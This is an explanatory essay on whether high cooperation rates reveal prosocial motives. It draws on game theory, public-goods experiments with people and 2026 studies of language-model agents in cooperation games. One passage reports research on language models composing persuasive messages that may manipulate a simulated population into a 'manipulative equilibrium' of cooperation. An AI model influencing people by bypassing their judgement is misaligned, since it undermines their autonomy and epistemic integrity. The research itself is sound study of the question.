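# Does cooperation show that a population is prosocial? Autonomy, epistemic integrity and fairness as tests

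## What does a high cooperation rate tell us, and what does it leave out?

In game theory and the behavioural sciences, cooperation means giving up something to benefit a group. People cooperate in this sense when they pay into a common fund or keep to a fishing quota, and computer programs do so when they give up points in a simulated game so that other programs gain. Researchers usually summarise this behaviour in a single number, the cooperation rate, which is the share of choices in which agents cooperate.

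People may cooperate because they care about one another, but they also cooperate because they expect something in return, fear a penalty, have been lied to, or have misunderstood the rules. A high cooperation rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a population has good character. We need to ask what the rate shows about the people or programs behind it, which is a question of evidence, and what makes a cooperative outcome acceptable, which is a question of standards. Two simple games make both questions easier to handle.

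### Two games

Most experiments on cooperation use a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, give the example of a public park. Each visitor saves effort by leaving litter behind, but if everyone does so, nobody has a pleasant park.

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker then supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each of them freedom for confessing while the other stays silent. If both confess,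 both go to prison, with early parole; if both stay silent, both receive only token sentences. Silence is the cooperative move, confession the defection. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces the sentences with points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

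If the other player cooperates, you get 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 point by defecting and none by cooperating. Defecting earns you more points in either case, and the other player can reason the same way, so two players who care only about their own points end with 1 each when they could have had 3. The same problem arises whenever a player does best by defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone.

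The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. In the version Pfattheicher and Keller used, four players each hold 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides the result equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. If everyone gives everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps his tokens while the other three give all of theirs, the pot grows from 60 to 96. Each contributor then ends with 24, while the free-rider ends with 44, made up of his share of 24 and the 20 he kept. Each token a player gives returns only 0.4 to her and brings the other three a total of 1.2. *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions in the one-shot public goods* explains that the dilemma holds whenever the multiplier is above one and below the number of players. It also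 notes that when a group plays repeatedly, even a selfish player may have reason to give, because giving now can draw larger contributions from the others later.

Pfattheicher and Keller's results show that a cooperation rate can leave people's motives unclear. Their 182 participants, all young men, played six rounds in changing groups and gave an average of 78 out of a possible 120 tokens, or about 65%. After each round, every player saw what the others had given and could pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. A player who gave nothing while everyone else gave everything would earn 44 tokens, 12 more than if everyone cooperated fully, so the others could cancel that gain by spending four tokens on punishment. Three quarters of the participants punished someone at least once. Some of the giving may have come from generosity and some from a wish to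 avoid punishment, and the average does not separate the two.

### What agents do, why they do it, and what comes of it

The word "cooperative" can refer to behaviour, motive or outcome. A cooperation rate measures only behaviour, and only coarsely. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test suite for AI agents built on large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots), calculates the rate by dividing the number of cooperative moves by the number of rounds. It also measures reciprocation, which is the probability that an agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated, minus the probability that it cooperates after its partner has defected. Suppose the partner cooperates in half of all rounds. An agent that tosses a coin every time and an agent that copies the partner's last move will both have a cooperation rate of about 0.5, but the coin-tosser will score 0 on reciprocation and the copier will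 score 1.

The copier is an extreme case of a conditional cooperator, an agent that contributes more when it expects or sees others contribute more. *The determinants of trust* measured this tendency in representative samples from six OECD countries. Participants with 10 units each stated how much they would give if the other three players gave 0 on average, or 1, and so on up to 10. The slope of these answers is 0 for someone who always gives 5 and 1 for someone who matches the others exactly. A population of matchers can have a high cooperation rate in one year and a low one in another without any change in what its members are like.

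An average cooperation rate also doesn't show how much individuals differ. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents repeated a networked prisoner's dilemma that human volunteers had played years earlier. In one condition, where the links between players changed every round, the people cooperated 32% of the time on average and the agents 36%. But the agents were far more uniform, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with 21 among the people.

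A high cooperation rate doesn't show why the members of a population cooperate. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) sorts the reasons that language-model agents give for their decisions into eight categories. Only one covers the wish to foster cooperation with others. The rest include avoiding retaliation, protecting a reputation, raising future payoffs, keeping control of the game and avoiding complexity. People also have mixed motives. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), which reports experiments in 134 Honduran villages, cites work on Ethiopian forest users who kept contributing where their communities put resources into monitoring and where more members were conditional cooperators. It also cites evidence that disapproval and shaming can sustain contributions even when no money is at stake.

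Two different motives can produce identical behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. One player, Ana, values an outcome at her own points plus *w* times the other player's points. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates if *w* is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so she cooperates if *w* is above 1/4. If her *w* is above 2/3, she therefore cooperates whatever the other player does. Another player, Ben, gives other people's points no weight but is fined more than 2 points each time he defects. Defecting leaves him with less than 3 points against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector, while cooperating gives him 3 and 0, so he always cooperates too, and both players have a cooperation rate of 1.

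Ana has a prosocial disposition, which is a stable tendency to give weight to the interests of others for their own sake, even when doing so brings no personal benefit. Ben does not. Prosocial alignment describes a population whose members act from prosocial dispositions. Because it concerns motives, a town full of people like Ben would lack it despite having a perfect cooperation rate. To tell Ana from Ben, an observer has to change the situation. If the fine is abolished, Ben defects while Ana keeps cooperating. This is an example of a transfer test, which checks whether agents still cooperate when partners, incentives or observers change.

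Psychologists have not settled whether "prosocial" should refer to motives. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, searched four leading journals and found that only 70 of 273 articles on these subjects defined them. Existing definitions differ over whether an act is prosocial because it is intended to benefit someone, because it actually does, or because the actor's society approves of it. In one of the paper's examples, a person prays in private for a friend's recovery, which is meant to benefit the friend but probably doesn't. In another, an employee flatters the boss, meaning to make the boss feel good and succeeding, but as a way to win a promotion. Both acts are prosocial if the test is intention, but only the flattery is if the test is actual benefit. Neither test covers what the employee ultimately wanted, which is what a claim of prosocial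 alignment is about.

Groups with the same cooperation rate can also benefit by very different amounts. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports experiments that doubled the return on each contributed token, from 0.4 to 0.8 for every member of the group. Average contributions fell by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, well within the margin of error. In the four-player game above, the same doubling would raise each player's earnings under full cooperation from 32 to 64. The cooperation rate also leaves out effects on people outside the group. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of Tucker's dilemma, the two prisoners are bank robbers, and their cooperation with each other is unlikely to benefit the bank's customers.

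### Two kinds of altruism

Part of the confusion about motives comes from the word "altruism", which biologists and psychologists use differently. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson distinguished the two senses in their book *Unto Others* (1998). In the biological sense, which they call evolutionary altruism, behaviour is altruistic if it lowers an organism's own fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing, and raises the fitness of others. This doesn't require a mind. A bacterium is altruistic in this sense if it makes an enzyme that feeds its neighbours but lowers its own fitness.

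A psychological altruist desires another's good as an end, not as a means to safety, praise or a clear conscience. Biological and psychological altruism can each occur without the other. The bacterium is a biological altruist even though it wants nothing. A father who sits up all night with a feverish child may want only that the child get well, but his care isn't biologically altruistic on one standard definition, which requires that an act reduce the agent's lifetime number of surviving offspring, because it helps his own child survive.

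Sober and Wilson also argued that natural selection has probably given human beings some motives that are altruistic in the psychological sense, but this claim is disputed. *Sober & Wilson’s evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* examines objections from the philosopher Stephen Stich, who finds three of their four evolutionary arguments unconvincing and holds that the fourth neglects findings from cognitive science and leaves room for egoistic explanations. The distinction holds whoever is right, and it matters for interpreting experiments. Economists define altruism as costly acts that confer economic benefits on others. A contribution in a single-round public goods game meets that definition under the rules of the game, whatever the contributor's motive. Showing that players were altruistic in this sense therefore doesn't show that they cared about one another.

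Cooperation therefore does not show that people have prosocial motives. In a village where armed men inspect every household's store and beat anyone who holds grain back, the villagers might share everything and have a cooperation rate of 1. Some of them might have shared anyway, but their sharing is no evidence of that. Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues, in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, would not even count it as prosocial behaviour, because they require an act to be voluntary, intentional and beneficial to others.

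People can also be prosocial without cooperating. Suppose a work crew agrees to dump its waste in a river at night to avoid the disposal fee, with each member taking a turn driving the truck. One member refuses because people downstream drink the water. Measured within the crew, she is a defector and lowers the cooperation rate, but she may be the only member moved by concern for anyone outside the crew. The rate alone doesn't show whether people are cooperating out of fear or refusing out of conscience.

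### Autonomy, epistemic integrity and fairness

If a high cooperation rate does not settle whether the cooperation is acceptable, we need other standards, and three have become prominent. Autonomy is an agent's capacity to act on its own values and reasons, though accounts disagree about what makes them its own. The villagers under guard lack autonomy. Epistemic integrity means that the beliefs supporting cooperation rest on honest information and are open to checking and dispute. Donors to a sham charity cooperate without it. Fairness means that the benefits and burdens of cooperation, including its effects on outsiders, are distributed in a justifiable way. The crew's arrangement is unfair to everyone who drinks from the river.

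De Curtò and de Zarzà posed the question in this form in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (March 2026), a paper on language models that compose persuasive messages for a simulated population. They asked whether the resulting cooperation reflects "genuine prosocial alignment" or hides a loss of autonomy, epistemic integrity and fairness. The parts of the question are much older, and they trace the contrast between genuine and manipulative cooperation to social philosophy and political theory. Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits people's judgement instead of giving them reasons. They use the term "manipulative equilibrium" for cases where such influence keeps cooperation high and stable.

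They also proposed a measure, the Ethical Cooperation Score (ECS). It is the product of four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

ECS = cooperation rate × autonomy × epistemic integrity × fairness

The score is a product, so a low value on any factor lowers it. If integrity and fairness are both 1, a population with a cooperation rate of 0.90 and autonomy of 0.70 scores 0.63, while one with a cooperation rate of 0.77 and autonomy of 0.98 scores about 0.75.

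The score has no separate factor for motive. Each simulated agent has a number for its prosocial disposition, and a higher number makes it more likely to cooperate, but this disposition affects the score only through the cooperation rate. The three ethical criteria judge how cooperation comes about and what it distributes, not whether anyone cares about others. A population can be prosocial and still lose these three goods, or keep them without being prosocial, although De Curtò and de Zarzà's question presents prosocial alignment and the loss of the goods as alternatives. Neighbours who clear snow for an openly advertised wage, on equal terms that each was free to decline, may satisfy all three criteria while thinking only of the money. The donors to the sham charity may be very kind, but they cooperate because they were deceived.

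## Can we infer people's motives from their cooperation?

Two entirely selfish players can cooperate in every round they play. We can prove this by having them repeat the prisoner's dilemma in the table above, with a probability *p* of another round after each one, so neither knows which round will be the last.

### Full cooperation between selfish players

Suppose each player cares only about her own points and cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every remaining round. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. We want to know when neither player can gain by departing from it.

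If both keep to the rule, each earns 3 points now, 3 more in the next round if it takes place (probability *p*), 3 more in the round after that (probability *p*²), and so on. The expected total is

3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3 / (1 − *p*)

A player who defects now gets 5 points, because the other is still cooperating. From the next round on the other player defects, so the best she can do is defect as well and collect 1 point a round. Her expected total is

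5 + *p* + *p*² + … = 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, and therefore

*p* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

If the chance of another round is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. If it is 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 points and defecting about 5.3, so a selfish player defects. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because she faces the same comparison in every round. The threat to keep defecting is also credible, because once each player expects the other to defect, a player who cooperated alone would earn 0 points instead of 1.

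Selfish players will not necessarily cooperate, however. If each expects the other to defect in every round, each does best by defecting, so both keep defecting. The same two people can therefore have a cooperation rate of 0 or 1, depending on what they expect of each other.

Behaviour gives an observer limited evidence about motives. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. When *p* is above 0.5, a selfish player who follows the grim trigger cooperates in every round with a cooperative partner. So does Ana, who gives the other player's points a weight of more than 2/3. A hundred rounds of cooperation are equally likely under either explanation, so an observer who started with even odds still has even odds at the end.

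The observer can learn more by changing *p*. In a single round, where *p* is 0, Ana cooperates and the selfish player defects. Changing *p* can also reveal milder generosity. If both players give each other's points a weight of 0.2, mutual cooperation is worth 3.6 a round to each of them, mutual defection is worth 1.2, and defecting against a cooperator is still worth 5. The same steps give a threshold of 1.4 / 3.8, or about 0.37. If the chance of another round falls from 0.5 to 0.4, selfish players can no longer sustain cooperation with the grim trigger, but mildly generous players can.

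Better statistics cannot replace such changes. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses people's choices in repeated public goods games to infer the goals that would explain them. No technique of this kind can distinguish between two goals that lead to the same choice in every situation the data cover.

### Playing only once

The most direct way to remove the influence of the future is to have strangers play a single round. A selfish player who understands a one-round public goods game gives nothing. In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr used such a game and also measured how people respond to one another's contributions. As in the four-player game above, each player had 20 tokens and the return was 0.4 per token. Each player first chose a contribution. She then filled in a table showing how much she would give for each average contribution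 from 0 to 20 by the others, much as participants did in the six-country study above. Economists call this the strategy method. Either answer could determine her earnings, so she had a reason to take both seriously.

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) report in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* that about half of the participants were conditional cooperators. About a third gave nothing, no matter what the others did. Many later experiments have produced similar proportions.

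Conditional cooperation does not fit simple altruism. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, but if she contributes it, it returns 0.4 to her and 1.2 to the others together. If she gives their earnings a weight of *w*, she should contribute when 0.4 + 1.2*w* is greater than 1, which means when *w* is above 0.5, so she should give everything or nothing, whatever the others contribute. Someone who gives more when the others give more must be responding to something else, such as a dislike of unequal earnings, a wish to repay kindness, or a habit of doing what others do.

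The strategy method rules out two selfish explanations. Players can't be giving in order to be repaid later, because there are no later rounds. A player's guess about the others can't explain the slope of her answers, because the table specifies what the others give. But the method relies on players knowing that they would earn more by giving nothing. Players also fill in 21 boxes, one for each possible average, and some may take this as a hint that their answers should vary.

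### Giving to computers

To find out how much giving comes from misunderstanding, experimenters have replaced the other players with computers. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, gave students 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A token was worth one cent if the student kept it and half a cent to every group member if she contributed it. Twenty students played in groups of four, and another 32 each played with three players they knew were computers. The experimenters fixed the computers' contributions in advance, told the students the total before each decision and reminded them that they could not influence it.

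Students in the computer groups lost money on every token they gave, and no other player gained. Yet they gave 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the human groups. If misunderstanding is equally common in both conditions, it accounts for 54% (28.6 / 52.8) of the giving in the human groups.

Houser and Kurzban listed several other reasons a student might give to a computer. She might want to save the experimenters money or avoid looking greedy in front of them, or she might not believe the instructions. Each of these would make the estimate of confusion too high. But students in the computer groups learned the others' total in advance, which may have made the incentives easier to see and so made the estimate too low.

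Giving fell from 46% to 14% over the ten rounds in the computer groups, but only from 62% to 51% in the human groups. Houser and Kurzban concluded that declining confusion could explain the whole decline in the human groups. But if confusion fell by 32 percentage points there too, then by their subtraction, giving from social motives must have grown from 16 points to 37. That is possible, though it may be more likely that people learn at different speeds in the two settings.

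Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) used the same method to study conditional cooperators in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*. Participants filled in contribution tables for games with computers, and they fell into the same types as people who play with other people. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more, and passing the usual control questions did not guarantee understanding. Burton-Chellew said in the University of Oxford's *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* that many conditional cooperators seemed to think generosity would make them money.

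In a larger experiment, reported in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), 845 people in Lausanne each filled in one table for human groupmates and one for computers that contributed at random. They had to click a button to confirm that they understood who was in their group.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
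| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Gave nothing in any row | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, which is what a well-informed person who cares about fairness to other players should do. Others may also have had social motives, because the classification depends on the pattern of a person's answers. Someone who gave generously to people and a little to computers could count as a conditional cooperator with both. Of the 761 participants who gave anything to people, 76% answered at least slightly differently for people and computers, although some of these differences may be noise.

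### Learning or disappointment

Contributions usually fall over repeated rounds of a public goods game, and researchers explain the decline in two ways. Conditional cooperators may give less because others disappoint them, or confused players may learn that giving loses them money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated these explanations by varying what 616 participants saw after each of nine rounds.

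Contributions fell from 49% to 18% in groups where players saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% in groups where they saw only their groupmates' contributions. In groups where players saw both, contributions fell about 1.5 percentage points a round faster than in groups where they saw only contributions. A player who fully understands the game can work out her earnings from the others' contributions, so seeing her earnings as well should make no difference to her. The faster decline is good evidence that many players were still learning the rules.

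The experiment provides less decisive evidence about disappointment. Contributions fell slightly faster in groups whose members saw each other's choices than in groups whose members saw nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 21 groups played without any information, which is too few to rule out a modest effect.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked people about their motives. Of the 568 who answered, 54% said they had mainly wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 28% to avoid unequal outcomes, 12% to help the group even at a cost to themselves, and 6% to earn more than the others. People have little reason to pretend to be selfish, so a wish to look good probably didn't inflate the 54% figure. But players who have just watched their group's contributions collapse may describe their motives differently from players who have not yet started.

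Other evidence on the decline in cooperation is mixed. Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* and favoured learning as the explanation. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared a standard game with one that gave players very limited information. Simple learning could not reproduce the pattern that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators, and the paper concludes that confusion alone does not explain cooperation and its decline.

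### The dispute in PNAS

If people give in public goods games because they are confused, better training should stop them from giving. *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) tested this in two experiments. Participants could not start until they had correctly answered ten control questions, on which they received feedback. They gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of behavioural types differed between the two settings. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences play a crucial role when people play with people, and that choices in such experiments reveal motivations. They suggested that people who gave to computers were mainly following social norms.

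Two critical letters followed in the same journal. Wang and colleagues had reported that only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other misunderstood the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that 74% of participants in the second experiment nevertheless wrongly answered the comprehension question from the 2016 study.

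The two questions are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues told participants that the others had contributed 30 units and asked how much to give to earn the most. The 2016 question was whether the income-maximising contribution depends on what the others give. Someone who wrongly believes that her gift will prompt the others to give more in the same round can answer zero to Wang's question, because it fixes the others' total, and still answer yes to the 2016 question. In the actual game, that belief would give her a selfish reason to contribute. Strømland and colleagues also cited an experiment with 2,042 participants in which about 40% failed a question similar to Wang's, even after passing a quiz.

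Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang and colleagues credited their training with reducing confusion but had no comparison group with less training. The participants also still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues maintained in their *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

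Much of the disagreement is about why people give tokens to computers. If these gifts are mistakes, people presumably make similar mistakes with human partners, so researchers should subtract the amount given to computers from the amount given to humans. If the gifts come from a norm of contributing one's share, the same norm is at work among humans, and subtracting them discards part of the social motive. Both explanations fit the same amount of giving, but an experimenter could help separate them by teaching some participants until they answered both comprehension questions correctly and then checking whether they still gave to computers. If they stopped, their earlier gifts would look like mistakes. If they continued, a norm or habit would be a more likely explanation.

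The experiments agree more than the papers' titles suggest. In both camps' experiments, people gave more to humans than to computers, by 24 percentage points in Houser and Kurzban's and by 4 in the Lausanne one. Misunderstanding alone does not easily explain a gap between two games with the same payoffs. Some social motive is therefore probably present, but its size varies greatly with the design, and the share of participants classified as conditional cooperators is a poor measure of it.

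### Different social motives

A gap between humans and computers still leaves open which social motive is responsible. Katuščák and Miklánek tried to separate the candidates in groups made up entirely of people, so that somebody always benefited from a contribution. Each participant filled in several tables, and from one table to the next the experimenters removed one reason for matching the others:

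- In the standard version, the others' contributions were their own choices, and all the motives could operate.
- When the others' contributions copied the choices of people outside the group, a participant could no longer be repaying her groupmates' kindness.
- When a computer generated the others' contributions at random, there was no human example to follow, but a participant could still try to keep earnings equal.
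- In the last version, each row of the table referred to an average of random numbers unrelated to what anyone contributed. Matching these numbers could not make anyone's earnings more equal.

People still matched the meaningless numbers. In the main estimate, confusion and similar factors accounted for about two thirds of conditional cooperation, dislike of inequality for a quarter, conformity for a tenth, and repaying kindness for almost nothing. In a follow-up where different people faced different versions, confusion and similar factors accounted for 59% overall and 45% among those who clearly understood the instructions.

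These percentages depend on the assumption that the motives add up. If people repay kindness only when doing so also makes earnings more equal, the method cannot cleanly separate the two motives. The category of confusion and similar factors also includes anchoring, people's tendency to shift their answers towards any number they see. Even so, the results suggest that many people who seem to be returning a favour would behave much the same if nobody had done them one.

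### Choosing not to know

Some people who act generously may mainly want to avoid seeing themselves as selfish. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested this in 2007 with a game in which one player decides how much money two players get. In the basic version, the decider could choose either $6 for herself and $1 for the other player, or $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal split.

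In another version, the decider still chose between $6 and $5 for herself, but she did not know how her choice would affect the other person. The other person's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, in which case the $6 option was best for both. She could click a button to find out for free. A little under half of the deciders did not click. Of the deciders whose hidden payoffs were the same as in the basic version, most took the $6.

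A fixed concern for the other person cannot explain this. Suppose the decider gives the other person's dollars a weight of *w*. In the basic version, she prefers the equal split if 5 + 5*w* is greater than 6 + *w*, that is, if *w* is above 1/4. In the hidden version, taking the $6 without looking gives the other person $3 on average, so it is worth 6 + 3*w* to her. If she looks, she can choose the equal split when the payoffs conflict and the $6 option when they do not, which is worth 5.5 + 5*w* on average. Looking is better if *w* is above 1/4, the same threshold as in the basic version, so everyone who chose the equal split out of concern for the other person should have looked.

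Some people may not have clicked because they were inattentive or rushing through the experiment. But the result makes it hard to treat the three quarters who chose fairly in the basic version as people with a stable concern for others. Many of them were apparently willing to be fair when they could see the consequences, but just as willing to avoid seeing them. Using computer partners would not reveal whether people give in order to think well of themselves, because someone with that motive has good reason to be more generous to people than to machines.

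### Cooperation under threat of punishment

Fehr and Gächter showed in experiments published in 2000 and 2002 that contributions can depend strongly on sanctions. As in Pfattheicher and Keller's game, players could pay to punish one another after each round. Contributions stayed high or rose when punishment was possible, and fell over the rounds when it was not. In the 2002 experiments no two players met more than once, so when a player paid to punish someone, only strangers would benefit from any improvement in that person's behaviour.

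People's motives for punishing free-riders are as unclear as their motives for contributing. Fehr and Gächter called this punishment altruistic because it was costly to the punisher and helped others, but they also found evidence that anger at free-riders drove it. A person can pay to punish a free-rider without thinking about the people the free-rider will meet next.

Contributions may collapse when punishment is removed even if only some people were giving from fear. A conditional cooperator who never feared a fine may also stop giving because she expects the others to stop. To separate these motives, experimenters can tell each player what the others will give, as the strategy method does, and compare her answers with and without the possibility of punishment.

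*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the effect of punishment varies. It reports games played by 7,100 people under 360 sets of conditions, which differed in group size, the number of rounds, whether players could chat and eleven other features. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80%. Most of the giving in these games therefore did not depend on peer punishment, but many groups played repeatedly or could talk to one another, which gave selfish players other reasons to contribute.

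Higher contributions did not make the groups better off on average. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything. Average earnings, net of the costs of punishment, fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave. Under some conditions they fell from 0.78 to 0.44, and under others they rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of the difference. In the second wave, which tested the findings on new conditions, the average fall was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and was not quite statistically significant.

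### Which changes reveal motives

Each of these experiments removes some reasons for cooperating and leaves others in place.

| Change to the situation | Reasons for cooperating that it removes | Reasons that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| No future rounds | Hope of repayment, reputation within the group | Misunderstanding, norms, concern for others |
| Anonymity | Praise and blame from other players | Self-image, a wish to please the experimenter |
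| No punishment | Fear of fines | Hope of repayment if the game continues |
| Computer partners | Concern for the other players' earnings | Misunderstanding, habit, generosity to the experimenter |

The changes do not always work as neatly as the table suggests. In *Disclosing Group Members’ Identities Reduces Cooperation*, Namibian villagers played a single round in groups of four, and nobody's individual contribution became public. Cooperation was lower in groups that sat together and knew who their partners were than in groups that never learned this. One might expect people to give less when anonymity removes social pressure, so anonymity must have had another effect too, perhaps keeping people from thinking about particular neighbours they distrusted or disliked.

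When contributions have declined and the experimenter unexpectedly restarts the game, contributions often recover. Researchers have taken this restart effect as a sign of prosociality, but *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes it to self-interest combined with false beliefs about the payoffs. Selfish players who believe they will earn more by giving early have a reason to give again after a restart.

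Non-human partners may also become less useful as a control. Houser and Kurzban's computers contributed predetermined amounts and could not react to anyone. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 Chinese students played prisoner's dilemmas with other people or with agents built on language models. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with humans, but this "machine penalty" disappeared when the agents acted fairly. It remained when they acted selfishly or altruistically. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) similarly found that the group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the labels "human" and "AI" did not. If people apply ordinary social norms to a machine, playing with one no longer removes social motives, and equal giving to humans and machines is no longer good evidence of confusion.

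Motives can also be tested by changing how much others gain from a contribution. In the four-player game, doubling the return on a token from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the weight an altruist must put on others' gains before she gives from 0.5 to about 0.08, because she now loses only 0.2 per token while the others gain 2.4 in total. If many people held weights between these values, contributions should rise sharply. However, *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that higher returns did not significantly increase cooperation. Only 2.8% of its participants said they had not fully understood the task, but such reports are weak evidence of understanding, since many people fail comprehension questions after passing a quiz. The result fits a norm of giving a customary share better than it fits a calculation of how much others will gain.

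The most informative design would combine these changes. People would play once, anonymously and without punishment, after showing that they understood the payoffs. They would play with both human and computer partners, and the amount others gained from a gift would vary. If people gave more to humans than to computers, and more when others stood to gain more, concern for others would be a reasonable explanation. If they also made the effort to find out how their choices affected others, self-image would be a less likely explanation. Such results can help estimate how common this concern is in a population. Judging one person's motives requires repeated choices by that person, because a single gift may be a mistake.

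Even then, the estimate applies only to the situations the experimenters tested. Someone who shares $10 with a stranger in a laboratory may not share a harvest in a bad year. Removing a reward or a threat can also alter the motive being studied, since payments sometimes weaken people's willingness to help for its own sake. Most cooperation rates come from settings where people know one another, expect to meet again and can punish those who let them down. Selfish people have good reasons to cooperate in such settings, so we can infer very little about motive from the rates until someone changes the conditions.

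## Do AI agents that cooperate have prosocial dispositions?

Researchers can change the conditions for AI agents far more thoroughly than for people. They can erase an agent's memory of a game, give it new partners or rerun it with different instructions. Several studies from 2026 use such changes to test whether agents built on language models keep cooperating when their original reasons to cooperate disappear.

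### Adding altruists to a group

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, ran 108 public goods games with ten players and ten rounds each. The players ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Each started with 10 tokens and chose in every round what share of its wealth to contribute. The game tripled the pot and divided it equally, so a contributed token returned 0.3 to the giver and brought the other nine players 2.7 in total. A player that values a token for another player at more than about 0.26 of a token for itself should therefore contribute everything.

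Each group contained zero, one or two altruists, simple programs that always contributed all their wealth. Hu and colleagues also varied whether players saw individual contributions or only the average, and whether they knew the game would end after ten rounds.

Without altruists, contributions typically started at about 55% of wealth and then fell. For DeepSeek-V3, the baseline in the statistical analysis, they fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One altruist almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1 point a round. Making individual contributions public helped about as much as adding one altruist. GPT-4.1 started highest and cut its contributions fastest when there were no altruists, while Gemini-2.5-Flash was the most likely to give more as the game went on.

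### Splitting a contribution into three parts

To find out why the altruists had this effect, Hu and colleagues asked each agent to predict the other players' average contribution before choosing its own. They then wrote each contribution as a sum:

contribution = others' actual average + (belief − others' actual average) + (contribution − belief)

The first bracket is the error in the agent's belief about what others will give, and the second is how far its own giving departs from that belief. Hu and colleagues treat this second difference as a measure of preference, calling an agent altruistic if it gives more than it expects from others and free-riding if it gives less. Altruists in the group made both brackets more negative. Agents with two altruists underestimated the others by about 5 percentage points more than agents with none, and altruists also lowered giving relative to belief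 by about 4 points. Hu and colleagues concluded that cooperation rose because the environment improved, while the agents' moral preferences deteriorated.

However, the equation holds for any numbers, because the beliefs and averages cancel out, so it can describe a contribution without showing what caused it. Suppose each of ten language-model agents gives 50% and expects 50% from the others. Both brackets are then zero. If two altruists replace two of the agents and the rest still give 50%, each remaining agent faces an average of about 61% from the other nine. If it now expects 55%, the equation reads 50 = 61 − 6 − 5. The agent now seems pessimistic and selfish, although it still gives 50%.

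The agents' pessimism could also arise because their expectations lag behind actual contributions. An agent that expects last round's average to repeat will guess too low whenever contributions are rising, as they did with two altruists. The results show that agents failed to match the higher contributions around them, but this doesn't establish that their concern for others declined.

### A last game with strangers

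After round ten, each agent played a single round with "9 new strangers", with no altruists and no record of past contributions. Only a summary of the agent's beliefs carried over. This is a demanding transfer test because the partners, the history and the prospect of future rounds all changed at once.

Agents that had played with altruists did not give significantly more to the strangers than agents that had not. The choice of model mattered much more. DeepSeek-V3 agents gave about 4 of their 10 tokens on average, GPT-4.1 agents gave very little, and Gemini-2.5-Flash agents remained generous. Hu and colleagues interpret this as compliance that depended on the context, with no lasting moral change.

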